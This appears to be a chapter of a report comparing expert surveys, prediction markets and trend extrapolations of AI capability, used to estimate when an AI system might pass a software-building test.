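In its best-known question, AI Impacts asked researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

HLMI is a far higher standard than Competent AGI. It covers surgery and laundry as well as programming, so it is closer to Ban's 2026 standard of every task in every job. Using the HLMI date as a date for proto-AGI is therefore a mistake, because HLMI would be much more capable.

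AI Impacts also asked a separate group about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people can. The wording about juries and adoption is nearly the same as for HLMI, but the dates are decades apart:

| Answers collected | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
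|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for December 2024 are from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. The difference is too small to matter here.

If anything, FAOL should become feasible before HLMI. A dentist's job consists of tasks such as reading X-rays, filling teeth and calming nervous patients. If machines could do every task better than people, they could do the dentist's job too. So once HLMI is feasible, FAOL should also be feasible, or very nearly.

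Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest it may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently depending on how the same event is described. "Every task" may make people think of separate skills, many of which machines already have, while "every occupation" may make them think of whole people at work, with responsibilities that a list of skills would leave out.

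The questions before the FAOL question probably led people to give later dates. AI Impacts first asked this group when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace nursery teachers until 2110, for example, can hardly say that they will replace everyone by 2050. People who answered about HLMI didn't have to think of the hardest case first.

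The two groups also had different instructions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse, which would push their dates later. This difference seems unlikely to explain the 69-year gap by itself, since the researchers would have to expect very long interruptions.

Part of the difference may come from the curves fitted to respondents' answers. In October 2023 the FAOL date was 93 years away, while the longest period AI Impacts usually asked about in its fixed-years questions was 50 years. For many people who answered those questions, the date would depend on how the gamma formula extends the curve beyond their answers. If someone gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, their fitted curve may not reach 50% for centuries, and a small change in their answer can move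 that point a long way. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Another set of answers supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate depends on a constant rate of progress, and an area such as image recognition can reach human level long before machines can do every task.

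HLMI sets the logical limit on the software test, so its date is the more useful one here. But an honest summary of the fourth survey has to give both 2042 and 2098, because either date alone can make the same researchers look impatient or sceptical.

### A panel that includes forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about 16 months newer than AI Impacts' latest survey answers.

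LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, and the system can't cost more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In the terms Morris and colleagues use, the 90th percentile is the standard for Expert AGI, one level above Competent. A footnote in the institute's report instead describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder to meet, and a panelist who had it in mind would probably have given a later date.

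The institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. It did not ask directly when such a system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. If the panel does agree, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065.

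The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which agreement comes before 2100, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people.

Asking about agreement has an advantage, since the institute can count a panel's votes. But experts are still arguing about GPT-6 Astra, and a majority of the panel might not accept that a machine meets the definition until years after it does. The question also makes the results hard to report correctly. In the forum thread *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, a reader welcomes a correction to an earlier LEAP report that had presented a forecast of what panelists would say as an ordinary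 probability. In the corrected sentence, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest description of AI in 2030, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

LEAP's date for AGI is eight years later than the 2042 from AI Impacts, even though LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do any physical work and HLMI does. But LEAP also requires a product that people can buy, performance at the 90th percentile and agreement among the panelists, and it allows for the possibility that none of this happens by 2100. It also surveys a different mix of people. The eight-year difference is therefore weak evidence that one group expects faster progress than the other.

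The panel's most useful question for the software test is about METR's time horizons. The institute asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The largest projects in the software test's sample protocol can take nine person-months, or about 1,440 working hours, which is 180 times the eight-hour threshold.

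### How earlier forecasts turned out

The forecast for simple Python code is the easiest software forecast to compare with events. OpenAI's Codex was already writing code on request in August 2021, but researchers still gave future dates for simple Python code in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. The 2023 date appears to be later than the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues' chart ranks tasks by how much earlier their dates became, and Python is near the bottom, among the tasks whose dates became later.

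This miss may be less bad than it looks. The gamma curve can't produce a date in the past, so even researchers who all thought the task was nearly done would have produced a date slightly in the future. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought AI could already do them. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future must be about something harder than what they had already seen. A survey date for a task is not evidence that AI can't do it yet, so readers should check what systems can already do.

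The 2028 forecast for the payment site seems to have been too late, though nobody appears to have published a test of that exact task. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 could build most of the web applications in Vibe Code Bench, which is very similar work. A leading laboratory with a year to prepare could probably now get a model to build at least the simpler kind of payment site. If so, the forecast is no longer much use for estimating how soon a system could pass the software test. The remaining doubt is mostly about security, because coding agents have done badly at it and mistakes on a payment site could do serious harm.

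LEAP's panelists underestimated progress on time horizons, and this was becoming clear before the survey closed. When it opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

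A similar thing happened with LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competition programming problems. The median forecast for its hard problems was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the forecast and the score may refer to different sets. Forecasts also varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. In September 2025, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, two of general knowledge and reading and one of mathematics.

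Researchers haven't always predicted dates that were too late, so their past errors aren't enough reason to make all the expert dates for AGI earlier. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across surveys and found that the dates for 15 were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were apparently more optimistic about most of those tasks than the researchers surveyed later, who had seen several more years of progress.

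Benchmarks also test the kind of work on which AI has improved fastest. A person could badly underestimate scores on programming problems and still be right about how long it will take machines to run a shop or fix a boiler. Past underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts about coding, but a much weaker reason to distrust the HLMI date, which nobody can check yet.

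### Missing answers and old answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey didn't reply, and neither did about 90% of those invited to the fourth survey. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarming view.

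Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have stayed away because of questions about risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. A 15% response rate isn't unusual for a survey with about 20,000 invitations, and a survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got 4%. Grace also found that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%.

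This is a strong reply about risk, the critics' main concern, but it doesn't settle the question of dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner, so the published date may be slightly too late. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names, so their researchers are probably underrepresented as well. These researchers see new coding agents first, and their absence could make the dates later, though they also have commercial reasons to expect success.

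Surveying AI researchers introduces a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Someone who thought AI was a dead end would be less likely to spend years publishing papers on it. Nobody can say with confidence whether these biases cancel out.

The answers are also old. By October 2026 the newest AI Impacts data were 22 months old, and the researchers surveyed had answered before agents converted Bun to another language or built a compiler that could compile Linux. The LEAP answers are newer, but they came four months before GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts on Metaculus and from the AI Futures Project change more often.

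A survey today might produce an earlier HLMI date than 2042, but past changes are too uneven to show by how much. The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in a little over a year, and then another five years earlier. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and she describes individual experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable. She also argues that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision.

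### The questions beside the software test

A survey's date for an event easier than the software test gives a rough earliest date for passing the test, and its date for a harder event gives a rough latest date.

| Question | Latest date for an even chance | How the event compares with passing the software test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code from a specification and examples | No useful date, since models could already do much of this in 2021 | Much easier. The programs are tiny and somebody else has settled the details |
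| Payment-processing site from scratch | By 2028 (October 2023 survey), and probably feasible already | Easier. It is one kind of program, and a laboratory may spend up to a year preparing for it |
| 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (April to May 2026) | Easier. The tasks can be far shorter than the test's projects, and no customer has to be satisfied with the result |
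| LEAP's AGI | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if the panel agrees before 2100 (April to May 2026) | Harder. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation at the 90th percentile, and most panelists have to agree |
| HLMI | 2042 (December 2024) | Much harder. It covers every task, including physical ones |
| FAOL | 2098 (December 2024) | Much harder. It covers every occupation, and should arrive at about the same time as HLMI |

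## Reading prediction platforms and trend forecasts

Members of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, each spread probability over a range of dates, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Members can revise their forecasts whenever they like, unlike people who answer a survey once, so the community forecast can change within days of a new system appearing. On 26 October 2026, the community gave an even chance of a "first weakly general AI system" by 3 September 2027 and of a "first general AI system" by 8 November 2030.

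Both dates are earlier than any of the survey medians for AGI or HLMI, largely because the Metaculus questions have much narrower conditions.

### The conditions behind the Metaculus dates

A Metaculus member, Anthony (2020), wrote the weakly general question. Its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no "weakly" in the title, and it lists four things that a single system must do:

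- Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.
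- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

None of these is a software task. The SAT condition also restricts how a developer may train the system, which has little bearing on the system's abilities. A model that learned from much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could refuse to count it even if it got every answer right.

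The stronger question does include programming. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives these conditions:

| Condition | Pass mark | Connection with building software |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | One well-designed demonstration | Slight. Finding out what a customer wants also takes conversation |
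| Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions, with suitable robotic hardware | One demonstration | None |
| A test of knowledge in many fields | At least 75% in every field and 90% on average | Indirect. Knowledge of a field helps to fill gaps in a request |
| Interview-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises | 90% correct, counting only the first answer | Direct, but the exercises are small |

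An APPS problem resembles the coding exercises that companies set for job applicants, such as finding the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. The problem statement specifies the exact input and required output, and a solution counts only if it passes all the tests. Such a problem is much closer to the survey item about simple Python code than to a dentist's booking app.

The model car requirement makes the Metaculus question harder for reasons unrelated to software. A system could pass the software test in 2027, and the question could still stay open for years until somebody connects the system to a robot with good enough hands. A forecaster who says 2030 may mostly be estimating when such a robot will be available.

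Critics hold that neither list requires generality, because developers know all the tasks in advance. A company could train an existing language model further on Winograd schemas, SAT papers and one Atari game, and meet most of the weaker conditions without improving the model at anything else. Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, but this only rules out combining separate programs and still allows training a single model on every item on the list.

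Defenders reply that a single system able to do four very different things could in practice do many others, and that nobody seems to have built a system just to pass the list. This reply is fairly convincing for the two-hour Turing test, since hostile judges can raise any subject, but weak for the model car and the programming exercises. The sample protocol for the software test avoids the problem by freezing the system before anyone chooses the projects. Metaculus has no such rule.

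Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry, that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities for itself might still qualify. The market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but that number deserves very little weight because there were only about seven traders and the result depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

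In another Metaculus question, closer to the software test, forecasters predict when an AI could, on request, build a programming tool that can itself create speech-transcription software "from scratch". Some commenters think that coding models can already do this, because a short standard script and public recordings are enough to train a mediocre transcriber. Others take "from scratch" to mean that the machine must invent a new design. The two groups are therefore forecasting different events in answer to the same question, as survey respondents may have done with the payment website.

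### How far the Metaculus dates have moved

People often quote Metaculus from saved copies or old screenshots. The copies of the stronger question differ by up to three years:

| When the copy was saved | Median for the "first general AI system" | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| After 29 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
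| March 2026 | September 2032 | Not shown |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | Not shown |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The February 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 figures come from a page the Longterm Wiki stored. The forecast for the weakly general AI question also moved, from 23 August 2028 in July 2026 to 3 September 2027 in October.

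The median moved three years later during 2025, while AI systems were improving quickly, and then moved most of the way back in three months of 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in those three months and probably contributed to the move back, although the copies don't include anyone's reasons. A plan that depends on the exact year shouldn't rely much on an estimate that can move two years in three months. The middle half of the October forecast, which spans more than eight years, better summarizes what the community believes.

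For the weakly general question, the middle half of the forecast runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The starting date was already a month in the past on 26 October, so forecasters were giving roughly a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. The date can be in the past because the answer is the day a developer first describes the system in public, even if the judges take much longer to agree that it qualifies.

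Manifold's copy of the stronger question shows an "expected" year of 2036. This is an average, which is usually later than the median of the same forecast because a small chance of a date late in the century pulls it up. Comparing it with Metaculus's 2030 would exaggerate the disagreement between the two sites.

### Extending METR's trend

Metaculus members don't have to explain the dates they predict, but readers can check each step of a trend forecast. The forecaster picks a quantity, measures how fast it has grown, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. For coding, the usual quantity is METR's time horizon.

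In March 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, would take log₂(2,000 ÷ 16), or about 7, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time and counting from March 2026 gives a forecast date. METR's January 2026 figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, and *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as seven months.

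| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | At 80% success | At 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 7 months | Spring 2030 | Summer 2031 | Spring 2033 |

People usually quote the 50% column, but a builder that fails half its projects is far from passing the software test. The sample protocol requires 57 successes in 60, or 95%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours. If a curve of METR's usual shape runs through its 50% and 80% horizons, its 95% horizon would be about half an hour. This estimate is rough because a few faulty tasks can distort results at such high success rates. But the choice of success rate clearly matters about as much as the choice of doubling time.

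The starting point is also doubtful. METR warned in January that its set contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and it later called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had that spring. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. If each doubling takes four months, uncertainty about this one measurement can shift the forecast by over a year.

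METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. In one task, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The software test also requires judgement, so a trend in checkable tasks may give too early a date for when a system will pass it.

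The doubling time may also change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It bases this prediction on limits to the growth of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can't grow much faster than their total computing power.

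So far, people who relied on the slower trend have had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, for the reasons above, but she doubted that growth would be slow enough over the rest of the year for her forecast to hold.

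### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's trend as one part of a larger model. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power that goes into an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They originally did this by choosing a time horizon that an automated coder would have and working out when the trend would reach it.

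In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's newer data that horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a single model, Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

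By August the forecasters wanted other methods, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their favourite is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

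Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which is 21 months and gives May 2028. Changing the inputs within the range of the evidence changes the answer a lot:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Date of an uplift of 20 |
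|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's middle estimate | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The top row relies on employees' estimates of their own speed, which the forecasters think are probably too high. The bottom row uses the low end of a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

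The other new method uses revenue. As AI Futures Project explains, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Nobody knows how much revenue such a company would have, either.

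All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Replacing a laboratory's coders

The coders at an AI company work on a few very large systems that they know well. Their colleagues are experts who can describe a problem precisely and will notice a bad solution. An automated coder could take over all this work without having to interpret ambiguous instructions from non-programmers, such as a librarian's "up to £2". It could also be poor at writing games or farm software, since the company needs neither.

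In other ways the automated coder is the harder milestone. It has to be fast and cheap enough to be worth more than an entire engineering department, and to maintain huge programs for years. A system can pass the sample protocol even if it takes as long and costs as much as a human team, and retains nothing from a project after it ends. Either milestone could therefore come first. The forecast date for an automated coder is mainly useful for estimating when engineering will stop being the obstacle to passing the software test, though working out what customers want could remain an obstacle after that.

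OpenAI has published survey results that give a rough indication of how far away the automated coder milestone was in October 2026. Its researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A company with an automated coder would be willing to give up all its software engineers. The 40% and 100% figures aren't quite comparable, because the survey was about research teams and covered only three months, but 40% is already a lot to give up for a software tool.

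### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation conducted inside Anthropic. It concluded that AI development there was about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts much earlier.

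This update is mainly about a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such a system would be better than top experts at virtually every task, including talking to customers and writing their software, so it would pass the software test. Anyone who accepts this forecast should think it at least as likely that some system will pass the test before 2028.

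Lifland and colleagues estimated their dates in several ways. Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending a trend in how much faster employees say they work gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, their reading of METR's result. The median date in those runs was February 2027. However, even with the most aggressive author's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so the February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs of a model that had just forecast poorly. Requiring the runs to also match a lower speed-up in May made the dates later.

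Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Outsiders can't check whether METR interpreted the removed evidence correctly, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for any future visit.

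Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. If so, progress could slow when spending slows.

Even people who take the report seriously disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hasn't changed much. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and most outsiders can't test those.

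### Games from one paragraph

Trend forecasts predict averages over many tasks. Cotra also made ten predictions about particular achievements in 2026, two of which are small software tests. Each test starts from a "high-level one paragraph prompt", much like the short request in the sample protocol.

In the easier one, an AI makes a decent visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and chooses what happens next. It must offer at least two hours of play and be about as good as the worst visual novels that people still buy on the games shop Steam. In January Cotra gave this an 80% chance by the end of the year. In the harder one, an AI makes either an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that she considers as good as Counterfeit Monkey, or a visual novel that she finds decidedly better than Long Live the Queen. She gave that a 20% chance.

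*Hurtling through 2026*, from Planned Obsolescence (2026), grades the predictions as of 13 August. Cotra thought AI could probably already make the easier game. Steam had several visual novels whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that people had given the AI much more than a single paragraph of guidance for most of these, but thought a good general-purpose harness could probably meet the strict wording of her prediction. AI had clearly not achieved the harder game.

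The two games differ mostly in quality. Both show text and respond to choices, which isn't difficult to code. The harder game needs ten hours of good puzzles and writing, and no automatic test can check whether they are good. If a customer asked for a game "that people will enjoy", a system could fail even if its program had no bugs.

Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol, so the verdicts aren't fully independent of the systems under test. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she acknowledges favours AI. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

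In her other categories, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she couldn't tell whether one could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 was clearly out of reach. She thinks an agent's lack of reliability and judgement would cause real trouble in a project the size of a wedding. Building a large software system for a hospital would probably expose the same weaknesses.

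### The slower view

Several prominent researchers expect general AI to take much longer, but their reasons don't all apply to software. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence because he thinks machines can't learn enough about the physical world from text. In 2022 he claimed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly within a year. That doesn't refute his broader view, since describing a moving object is much easier than handling one. But even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, a system could still pass the software test soon, because building a booking app requires very little physical understanding.

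Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He expected it to take that long to solve problems such as agents' inability to keep learning and their trouble using computers. Agents have since become much better at using computers. Lasting memory is still a serious gap, but a system could pass the sample protocol without it. Someone who agrees with Karpathy might therefore expect a system to pass years before AGI arrives, and would then have good reason to deny that passing showed general intelligence.

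Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and in 2022 he predicted that AI would still fail the 10,000-line software task in 2029. Human programmers would usually fail it too, so the prediction is easier to win than it sounds. The odds of his bet with Miles Brundage are better evidence of Brundage's optimism than of Marcus's pessimism. Marcus risks $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so his side is worth taking for anyone who thinks AI has at least a one-in-eleven chance of falling short. Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning to break even.

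Naam uses measurements from real work to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates that forecasters derive from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. He concludes that the charts behind predictions of imminent superintelligence are wrong about real work.

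Part of the gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. If that explained a tenfold difference at OpenAI, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues, more importantly, that performance on real work is also improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks. He finds that the horizon at OpenAI for 80% success grew far less between June and October than the benchmark trends predict.

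OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If the tasks in the two months were comparable, the length of tasks agents could complete at these rates more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's older trend. Both findings may be correct, because agents can improve quickly at long tasks and still fail too many short ones. Naam's measure is more relevant to the software test, because the test requires a high success rate.

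The results also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks for launching them. They completed only 25% of tasks that required writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models for users, work that an automated coder would have to take over.
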